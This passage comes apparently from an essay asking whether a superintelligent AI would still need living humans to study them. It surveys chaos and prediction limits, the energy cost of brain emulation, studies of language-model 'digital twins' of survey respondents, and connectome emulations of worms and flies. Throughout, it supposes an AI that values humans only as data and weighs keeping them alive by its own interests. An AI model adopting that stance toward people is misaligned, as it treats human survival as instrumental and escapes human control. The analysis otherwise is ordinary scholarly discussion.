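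A rough calculation helps to sort this out. University of Liverpool's *Newton’s Snooker Challenge*, a set of lecture slides, does a version of it for a 100-kilogram snooker referee. From a metre away, the referee's gravity accelerates a ball by about $6.7 \times 10^{-9}$ metres per second squared. In one second this moves the ball about 3.3 billionths of a metre off course. Suppose each ball has diameter $D$ and must travel a distance $d$ to reach the next. A ball that strikes slightly off-centre, by an amount $b$, sends the next ball off at an angle of about $b/D$, so that ball arrives off-centre by about $bd/D$. At the $n$th impact the error is roughly

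$$b_n = b_1 \left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If billiard balls about 5.7 centimetres across lie 57 centimetres apart, the error grows tenfold with each impact. It reaches 3.3 centimetres at the eighth impact and would be 33 centimetres by the ninth, so the ball misses. If the balls are a metre apart, the ball misses at the seventh impact. Both figures for bystanders are therefore plausible, and they differ only in how far apart the balls are. But an electron ten billion light years away pulls so weakly that its effect would matter only after more than ninety impacts on the 57-centimetre table. The figure of 56 almost certainly applies to the gas, where errors grow much faster because molecules travel a couple of hundred times their own diameter between collisions.

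The physicist Rhett Allain, in *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?*, tried to reproduce the claim about the ninth collision with a computer model and couldn't. The player's gravity shifted his last ball by only 0.019 millimetres. He wondered whether Berry had made a mistake, but acknowledged that another arrangement of balls might behave differently. The spacing of the balls probably explains the small shift. Allain put his first target 20 centimetres from the cue ball, and if all the gaps were about that size, the formula gives an error of less than a tenth of a millimetre at the ninth impact.

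More computing power does little to overcome chaos. On the table with 57-centimetre gaps, the AI would have to measure the first ball ten times more accurately to predict one more impact. AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* explains that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing a ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom. An error that small would still make the ball miss by about the tenth impact. The same arithmetic applies to larger objects. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, and according to Berry (2001), *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, errors in predicting its motion grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 days. Measuring Hyperion a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by less than two years.

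### Predicting people and sampling them

At least one process in human life, conception, is very sensitive to small changes. A delay of a second can change which sperm reaches the egg, and so which child is born. Even a nearly perfect simulation of Ines's town would soon contain different children from the real town, and after a few generations none of the same people. If an AI wants to know in detail what will actually happen to humanity, it will have to keep humanity alive and wait, because no simulation can predict that.

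Finding out what could happen is a different task from forecasting what will happen, as a simple formula shows. The formula replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$, over and over. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and so on. A small error roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps. Yet for almost every starting value, the sequence spends one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. Somebody who got the starting value slightly wrong could not predict the fiftieth number but would still get this proportion right.

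Weather is similar. According to the PPPL notes, chaos may make it rain in New York on 28 July instead of 30 July, or six times in the month instead of seven, but it can't make it snow there in July. Forecasters can't predict the weather at three in the afternoon three months from now, but climate scientists can try to predict its statistics.

The physicist John Sommerer distinguishes predicting a system's exact state from predicting its overall outcome, and warns that sometimes even the outcome can't be predicted. In systems with riddled basins of attraction, every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different one. If Ines's life were like this, no measurement would let the AI predict whether she would ever finish her novel. But the AI could still simulate her life a thousand times with tiny variations and count how often she finished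 it.

Chaos doesn't stop an AI from sampling possible human lives in this way, provided that its model is right. It may even help, because slightly different starting points lead to different lives. Rare lives are harder to sample. To see a one-in-a-billion life, the AI might need about a billion runs, unless it knew how to steer the simulation towards unusual lives without producing impossible ones.

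### When the model is wrong

A simulation built from records of past humans may be badly wrong about conditions that none of them experienced. In the example above, suppose the true multiplier is 4 but the AI has estimated it as 3.8, an error of 5%. The true process spends about 14% of its time above 0.95. The AI's version never exceeds 0.95, however many times the AI runs it, because the maximum of $3.8x(1-x)$ is 0.95.

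Running the model more often corrects only the errors that come from chance. If a model is wrong by a constant amount $B$, and its individual runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared error after $n$ independent runs is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose that 45% of people would leave a society with some untried law, but the simulation has them leave 30% of the time. After a million runs, the AI will estimate 30% with a chance error of about a twentieth of a percentage point, but its estimate will still be fifteen points too low.

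An AI could look for such errors by building several models and comparing their predictions. If the predictions differ, at least one model must be wrong, but predictions that match may still all be wrong in the same way, because the AI fitted the models to the same past records. For example, two rules for how grief fades might match every human life on record and give opposite results for someone aged six hundred. If both rules fit the records equally well, more analysis of those records won't show which is right.

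A very intelligent observer may need less new evidence than people expect. In *That Alien Message*, a short story by Yudkowsky, humanity receives about four million bits (roughly half a megabyte) from flickering stars and works out a surprising amount about the senders' universe. A superintelligence might do much better with a scan of every brain on Earth. But even in the story, theorists still have two dominant models after years of work. Intelligence can reduce the number of hypotheses that fit the data, but choosing among the rest requires an observation for which they make different predictions.

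What the AI would need to observe depends on its model. If it uses behavioural models, whose errors researchers have begun to measure, it may need to see people in the new conditions, because patterns in past behaviour may not hold there. Engineers are still far from building a human brain emulation, but one would be less exposed to this problem, since nerve cells would presumably follow the same chemistry when people lived under an untried law. Its errors would come from whatever its makers had left out. The AI might find some of these omissions by experimenting on living tissue, without keeping whole people alive, but an omission that mattered only after three hundred years of life would be very hard to find that way.

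Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagined an AI that gets fresh data from thousands of planets, each with real people living under an artificial sky.

### Estimating what remains unseen

An observer who keeps watching people needs some way to judge how much is left to discover. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives one. If a sample contains $N$ observations, and $N_1$ of them belong to kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

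$$\frac{N_1}{N}.$$

To see why, imagine taking one observation out of the sample. Its kind is missing from the rest only if the full sample contained that kind exactly once. So $N_1/N$ is the share of observations that would have been new to someone who had already seen all the others.

Suppose the AI reads 1,000 human novels and sorts them by plot, and 120 plots turn up exactly once. The chance that the next novel has a new plot is about 12%, so it is worth reading on. After 10,000 novels, 150 plots have turned up exactly once, and the chance has fallen to about 1.5%. Many unseen plots could still remain, each so rare that together they make up only that 1.5%, and an AI that valued rare plots highly might still want to see them.

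The estimate also depends on how finely the AI distinguishes between things. If it counts two novels as the same only when every word matches, every novel is unique, so the chance that the next one is new stays at 100%. The AI would never run out of novelty, but most of it would be trivial. Its interest in people therefore depends partly on which differences it counts.

A more serious limit is that the formula assumes the next observation will come from the same source as the sample. Suppose the AI has its simulated people write a million novels, and only ten plots appear exactly once. The estimate is 0.001%, which applies only to the simulator's novels, but the AI might conclude that it has nearly exhausted human fiction. If it then collects 1,000 novels from living writers and 30 of them have plots the simulator never produced, about 3% of what living people write is missing from the simulation,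 which the AI could not have learned by running the simulator again.

### The energy needed to run a person

Living people would have another advantage if they used much less energy than simulated ones. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Published estimates of how many operations per second it takes to simulate a brain differ enormously. The operations are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

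*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several methods of estimating the answer and draws on conversations with more than thirty experts. One method counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as part of the visual system. A third uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature that minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and less than 10% likely that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed. He stressed that the science is far from settled.

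His estimates are for matching what brains can do, and reproducing a particular brain could take much more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation would need about $10^{18}$ operations per second at the level of firing neurons, $10^{22}$ if it also includes the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and $10^{25}$ if it adds the chemicals inside the cells.

Leading AI chips in 2026 perform very roughly $10^{12}$ operations per joule at the reduced precision common in AI work. Using that round figure, the comparison looks like this:

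| Operations per second | Basis of the estimate | Power for one brain | Compared with a 100-watt body |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | Carlsmith, low end of plausible range | 10 watts | one tenth |
| $10^{15}$ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 1 kilowatt | 10 times |
| $10^{17}$ | Carlsmith, high end of plausible range | 100 kilowatts | 1,000 times |
| $10^{18}$ | Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 1 megawatt | 10,000 times |
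| $10^{22}$ | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10 gigawatts | 100 million times |
| $10^{25}$ | Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10 terawatts | 100 billion times |

The simulated Ines and the living one use the same amount of energy at $10^{14}$ operations per second. Below that, the simulated Ines uses less. In the last row of the table, she would use about half of all the power humanity now consumes.

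But the body's 100 watts exclude the energy lost in growing its food. Crops typically turn less than 1% of sunlight into food, so a living person needs at least 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of the same light would supply 2 kilowatts of electricity, enough for $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. If the AI counts sunlight, Carlsmith's central estimate slightly favours the simulation, but every estimate from Sandberg and Bostrom still favours the living person by a factor of hundreds or more.

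The simulation's figures are probably also too low, because they cover only arithmetic, and computers also have to store and move information. Carlsmith mentions one researcher, Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* measured communication instead of arithmetic, and estimated that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the day. A simulated person would also need a body and surroundings, though many people could share one simulated town.

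Running a simulation faster doesn't reduce the energy per simulated year, since the computer does the same operations in less time. But the AI can pause a simulation when it has nothing to learn from it, while living people still need food. If Ines is informative for one year in fifty, the AI could run only that year, provided it could identify the year in advance and start from a suitable state. This would be difficult if her life were irreducible, because the AI might have to simulate the years before it.

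## Experiments with language models that imitate people

Nobody can yet test an emulation of a human brain, but researchers have tested many behavioural models of people. They usually build these models from large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can answer a question as a particular person might. The researchers then ask the person the same questions and compare the answers. These experiments give some idea of how well a simulation that takes little computing power would predict Ines. Researchers also repeatedly find that simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, which is a serious fault for an AI trying to explore the full range of human possibilities.

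### Scoring a simulation against its subject

Park and colleagues interviewed the 1,052 Americans in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewer with a synthetic voice asked each person for their life story and their views on current issues, and chose follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played the economic games mentioned earlier and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

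The researchers asked participants the same questions twice because people don't always give the same answer. They misread questions, change their minds or never had a firm opinion. Participants matched only 79.5% of their own earlier answers, so the researchers judged the simulations against that figure instead of expecting a perfect match. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the best-known result from 2024, a score of 85%, means the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own. Simulations given only demographic facts scored about 70%.

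Such ratios sound more impressive than they are. A program that gave everyone the sample's most popular answer to each question would match 59.3% of the answers, which is already 75% of the participants' own consistency. Nor is that consistency an upper limit. Suppose Ines gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, and the other answer the rest of the time. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability

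$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, her two answers agree 82% of the time, but a simulation that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. A simulation that matches people's answers as often as they repeat them could therefore still be made more accurate.

Park and colleagues later reran the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographic facts, it matched 60.4% of the answers, barely more than the program that always picks the most popular answer. The interview alone raised the score to 69.4%, and answers to other survey questions alone to 69.3%. With both, the model reached the 72.8% mentioned earlier, about two thirds of the way from that program's score to the participants' own consistency. A smaller model reached 75.2% after the researchers trained it on other participants' interviews and answers.

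Much of this success comes from inference. The interviews contain the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but they give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model can apparently start from an outline of a person and infer the rest from general patterns among people. This should work best for people who fit those patterns.

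(Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.)

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that has enough information about one person to answer in that person's place. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building twins, with more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. When the model predicted answers withheld from it, its accuracy was 87% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again.

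Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. Each twin was GPT-4.1, given all of one person's earlier answers in its instructions. To calculate accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the person's answer and the twin's as a percentage of the scale's range, and subtracted it from 100%. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the range, so the accuracy is 83%.

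| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Language models given hundreds of a person's answers reached an accuracy of 74.8%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than with demographic facts. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

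The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher, and the personal answers did improve it. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen without better accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based only on demographics might both answer 3, while twins that also use personal answers might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are wrong by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

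Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is weak. If the answers follow bell curves, then when two people differ, their twins differ in the same direction about 56% of the time. An AI that used such twins to predict whether Ines or her neighbour would be more likely to emigrate would do little better than chance. Of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1 reached the highest correlation, 0.232, at a setting that makes its answers less random. Part of the shortfall comes from the participants' own inconsistency, which would limit even an ideal twin.

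These results look much worse than Park's, partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's 2024 interview study correlated each person's answers with their simulation's across many questions. A model can do well on that measure by knowing which questions almost everyone answers with a high number. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and correlated people's answers with their simulations' across different people.

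It is harder to explain why Peng's twins answered more like a model with no personal information than like their human counterparts, while Park's simulations did the opposite. In a sample of 200 people, Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, given interviews and surveys, agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The newer model and the interviews may both have helped. It may also matter that Park's simulations predicted answers to a standard survey from other answers to that survey, while Peng's twins were tested on entirely new studies.

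Weak digital twins would do little to reduce the number of living people an AI had to question. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that a twin is worth using only if it predicts enough of the variation among people to justify the effort of building it. If an AI uses twins to sharpen an estimate based on real people's answers, the standard statistical method can reduce the estimate's variance by at most $r^2$, the square of the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is at most 4%, so the AI would still have to question at least 960 people instead of 1,000.

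### Predicting the next choice

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, used records of what people did in psychology experiments rather than what they said about themselves in interviews and surveys. The team trained a language model further on more than 10 million trials, in which about 60,000 people performed 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted behaviour better than every model that psychologists had designed for a single task.

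Centaur's admirers see it as a source of artificial participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes its data as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, and suggests simulating specific people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur's behaviour differs systematically from people's when it acts on its own.

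A model can be good at predicting a person's next choice and still behave unrealistically when it runs on its own. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and picks the same one as last time in nine cases out of ten. A program that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time if it sees each real choice before predicting the next. If it has to generate the choices itself, it will stay at one machine forever. Centaur is far more sophisticated, but it can have the same problem. The AI that scanned Ines needs simulations that can run unaided for decades, because there will be no living Ines to supply her latest decision.

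Other critics question whether Centaur is a model of thinking at all. Pirolli, who works on theories of cognition, calls the approach a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He also notes that the team toned down its claims between the first version and publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a system could produce the same outputs as people without thinking, so Centaur's match with people's outputs does not show that it thinks as they do.

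This objection matters if the AI wants to know what people would do when conditions change, not just what they do in familiar tasks. If a model matches people's choices through a different process, we have less reason to expect it to keep matching them under untried laws. When Peng and colleagues built twins from Centaur instead of GPT, the twins did worse on the new studies, though the researchers acknowledge that Centaur's older base model or their own formatting may be the cause.

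### The right average with the wrong spread

A simulation can predict a population's average very well and still misrepresent the people in it. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a large test of this. Pew, an American polling organisation, used Claude Opus 4.6 to create simulated twins of people who had taken three of its surveys in early 2026, then asked the twins the same questions, nearly 300 in total. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each twin's profile included demographic facts, voting history and 71 further items from an earlier survey of political attitudes. The twins answered one question at a time, with access to their previous answers.

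On average, the twins' results differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points. On abortion, however, they seemed to do very well. Pew found that 60% of Americans thought it should be legal in all or most cases, and among the twins the figure was 62%. The full answers look different:

| Abortion should be | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
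| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

The twins' answers vary less than the people's, which a comparison of averages would miss. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the average is 2.27 for the people and 2.24 for the twins, but the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is 0.94 for the people and 0.67 for the twins. About a third of the people chose one of the two extreme answers, compared with 13% of the twins. An AI that studied the twins would conclude that almost nobody wants to ban abortion in every case, when one American in nine does.

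Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that on 47% of the questions, no twin chose at least one of the available answers, whereas in the human surveys somebody chose every answer. The problem extended to facts about people's lives. No twin reported sleeping four hours a night or less, or ten hours or more, although 7% of adults report one or the other. Only 1% of the twins reported having visited ten or more countries, compared with 13% of adults.

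On a subset of the questions, Pew compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.1 and found that Claude made the public look too moderate while GPT made it look too extreme. An AI therefore could not correct such errors just by moving every answer away from the middle.

Simulated groups also become caricatures. Pew's twins put the share of Hispanic adults who were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup at 97%, but the true share was 43%. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, which Park and colleagues cite, language models that replace human participants can "harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups". A national total can hide this completely. If two parties of equal size split 60 to 40 and 40 to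 60 on a question, a simulation in which everyone takes their party's majority view will still give the correct total of 50%, but it will leave out the 40% of each party who disagree.

The simulated people also know too much. Nearly all of Pew's twins knew which right the First Amendment protects, compared with 52% of adults, and people were about four times as likely as twins to say they were not sure. In Park's economic games, the simulated players came closer than the real ones to the choices that would earn them the most money. Ignorance and bad decisions have shaped much of human history, so an AI that used these models to explore other histories would probably produce ones that were too sensible.

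Newer models can reproduce the distribution of a population's answers much more closely. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated distribution to match the real one. By this measure, the error in Pew's abortion example is 21%. On new questions about European opinion, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged an error of 3.3% after seeing a few examples, and the study's own system, which runs on a laptop, averaged 4.7%.

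The comparison with Pew is loose because the European system used no interviews or individual training records, while Pew tried to imitate each respondent separately. Large errors were also less likely on the European questions. On another set of questions, using the national figure gave an error of 5.6%, which the study's system reduced to 4.5%.

### Sameness in what the models write

The AI in the case also wants to know what people could write, so it matters whether language models produce varied work. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argued that they don't. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) recounts its best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

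Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 more recent models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6%. Jiang's team also shared responses from 43 models with them, and in those a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the responses had one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones, and that the second cluster did not exist.

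To measure variety they used the effective number of ideas. If idea $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the total, this number is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The effective number of ideas is 4 when four ideas are equally common, and lower if one of them dominates. For all the responses about time, it was 6.2. But some models listed several metaphors, and most of the rare ideas appeared only in those lists. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. The models could produce unusual metaphors but seldom did so when they gave just one.

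It is still unclear whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. A group of human writers might also overuse the comparison of time to a river, which goes back at least to Heraclitus. Jiang's team did not collect human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so they left them out.

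Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how Jiang's team measured similarity between texts, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Jiang's team reported that 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same prompt scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. But when Schaeffer's team looked only at pairs that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% still scored that high, because both texts answered the same prompt in a similar style. Compared with those pairs, the responses Jiang's team studied were still more alike, but by much less than the original comparison with answers to unrelated prompts suggested.

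### Getting the variety back

Changing the instructions helps a little. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to guess what most language models would say and then do something else. The language became more varied, and the most common idea's share of the responses that could be sorted by idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

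Giving the models more information about real people helps more. In Park's study, answers from simulations based on demographics were 70% as spread out as the participants' answers, and using interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. In the demographic simulations, a person's opinion on one subject also predicted their opinions on others much better than it does in real life. The average strength of the correlation between two survey questions was 0.36, compared with 0.12 among the participants. Using interviews and surveys reduced it to 0.21.

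Training on people's recorded behaviour can also improve the spread of a model's answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that their best model's predictions became 36% more aligned with the distributions of responses in studies that were not in its training data. The smaller model that Park and colleagues trained was also less distorted than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of their measures, but in the economic games it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

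The methods that worked best all relied on large amounts of data from living people. An AI that had already collected the data could go on using it after those people had died, but it would have trouble if it started to replace the data with the output of its own simulations. Suppose one person in a thousand holds some unusual belief, and the AI trains each new simulator on 1,000 people generated by the last one. The chance that such a sample contains nobody with the belief is

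$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Once the belief is missing from the sample, later simulators can't learn it from earlier ones. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. Common beliefs would survive, so the simulated population would still look normal in most respects. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar loss of rare cases in real models trained on the output of earlier ones, and called it model collapse.

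The AI could prevent this by including the original human records in every round of training. That would preserve the unusual beliefs already recorded, but it would not add any that people had yet to invent. Living people could supply new ones, although the failed pilot on metaphors suggests the AI would have to make sure they weren't asking a language model for help.

### Questions with no recorded answer

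Language models can sometimes predict what people will do in situations researchers have just devised. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on 105,165 people. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. Correlations were also high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain the model's accuracy.

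But a model can predict which of several changes will matter most and still be badly wrong about how much each will matter. In Park's five experiments, the fullest simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, although the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92. An AI that tested an untried law on these simulated people would tend to greatly overestimate how much the law would change real people's behaviour.

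The twins in Peng's studies sometimes appeared to reproduce published findings rather than the answers of their human counterparts. People often stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. The classic experiment was probably in their training data. Pew's twins were also inaccurate about current events. Only 3% of them answered that they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of adults, and their answers overstated President Trump's approval rating by 12 points.

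An untried law or a thousand-year life is much further from anything on record than a new survey question is, and the AI would have no living people to check its answers against. Accurate answers also can't show whether a twin experiences anything.

These experiments also don't set a limit on what future simulations can do. Most of them tested models that developers have since replaced, and all of them gave the model very little information about each person. Even Peng's twins were each based on only about 128,000 characters of text, which is shorter than most novels. A complete scan of Ines's brain would contain far more information, but the AI would have to be able to turn the scan into a working model.

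## Attempts to reproduce brains in computers

A brain emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour, which none of those language models was built to do. Nobody has completed an emulation, even of a worm with about 300 neurons. But several teams have built partial emulations of small animals, and their results show fairly clearly what the AI would need besides its scan of Ines.

### From tissue to a running model

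With present methods, researchers would start while Ines was alive, by recording how her neurons responded to one another and to what she saw and did. After her death they would preserve, slice and image her brain. Software would trace each neuron through the stack of images and mark the synapses, and people would correct its mistakes. This would give them a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

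The researchers would then need a rule for how each cell and synapse behaves. A common simple rule is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron's voltage $V$ drifts back to a resting level while incoming signals push it up or down:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = V_{\text{rest}} - V + \sum_j w_j\, s_j(t).$$

Here $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage drifts back, $s_j(t)$ is the signal from neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is the strength of its connection. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane.

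Finally, the researchers would run the model, connect it to a simulated or robotic body, and compare its activity and behaviour with the original's. A mismatch would mean an earlier step had gone wrong.

The hardest step is working out how the cells and synapses behave. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but reveal little about the chemicals it releases or the receptors that detect them, both of which affect its strength.

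A small example shows why a wiring diagram alone is not enough to reproduce a brain's activity. Suppose a neuron connects back to itself, and at each step its activity is $w$ times what it was before. The same wiring diagram describes all three of the following cases. If $w$ is 0.9, the activity falls to about half a percent of its starting level after 50 steps. If $w$ is 1.1, it grows 117-fold over the same 50 steps. If $w$ is −0.9, it swings above and below its normal level as it fades.

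Recording the neurons helps, but different settings can produce the same recording. If two synapses onto a neuron always act together, a recording shows only their combined strength. Strengths of 3 and 1 would look the same as 2 and 2 until one synapse stopped acting. To distinguish such cases, researchers alter the genes of an animal's neurons so that light can switch the neurons on or off, then watch what changes.

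These experiments and all recordings need a living animal. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch each firing. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out individual cells only in the top millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. In people, a single probe inserted during surgery has recorded about 100 neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible, but that is a strong claim because it has to hold for instruments that haven't been invented yet.

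If they are right, anyone who wants to emulate a human will have to learn from smaller animals how structure determines function, then apply those rules to a map of a human brain. The AI in the case could also stimulate living human brains and observe how they respond, which would give it another temporary reason to keep some people alive.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The map, pieced together from five worms, showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, but nobody has built a software worm that does everything a living worm does.

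Zanichelli and colleagues describe several reasons. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much this matters. Neurons also influence cells they don't touch, by releasing chemicals that spread through the body. When one team stimulated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals, and none of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed includes them.

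The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate the others from related channels in different animals. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes 136 neurons and 14 types of ion channel, and its virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But its makers checked the electrical behaviour of only five neurons against direct recordings. They adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recorded activity. Unlike living worms, the model does not learn, sleep or search for mates.

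Another team trained neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its recent brain activity, without modeling the biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. The team estimated that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Researchers haven't finished simulating the worm's nervous system because they don't know enough about how its parts behave. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since the nervous system is small enough to simulate on a home computer.

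### The fly brain

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. The FlyWire project mapped them and more than 50 million synapses, and the human corrections alone took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues then built the simplified whole-brain model mentioned earlier. They set its one constant, which scales every connection, so that strong stimulation of the fly's sugar sensors would drive one feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate.

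The model also relies on software's guesses about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. It leaves out gap junctions, and its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many neurons in a living brain fire spontaneously. Still, 91% of its 164 predictions agreed with experiments. In some of these experiments, researchers switched particular neurons on or off in real flies to see whether feeding or grooming changed.

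This is good evidence that a wiring diagram contains a lot of information about behaviour. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and antennal grooming, in which a taste or touch leads fairly directly to a movement. The model doesn't represent what the fly has learned or how hungry it is, so it would probably do worse on behaviour that depends on either.

Knowing what a circuit is for can make up for some of the missing measurements. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The model's neurons developed responses that experimenters had found in real flies, and the results depended heavily on having the right connections. This approach will be harder to apply to Ines, because nobody knows what task the circuits behind her half-written novel evolved to perform.

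### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) presented it as a real copy of a biological brain. The company's own, more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of parts that other researchers had already published: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's model of vision, and a simulated body with 87 joints.

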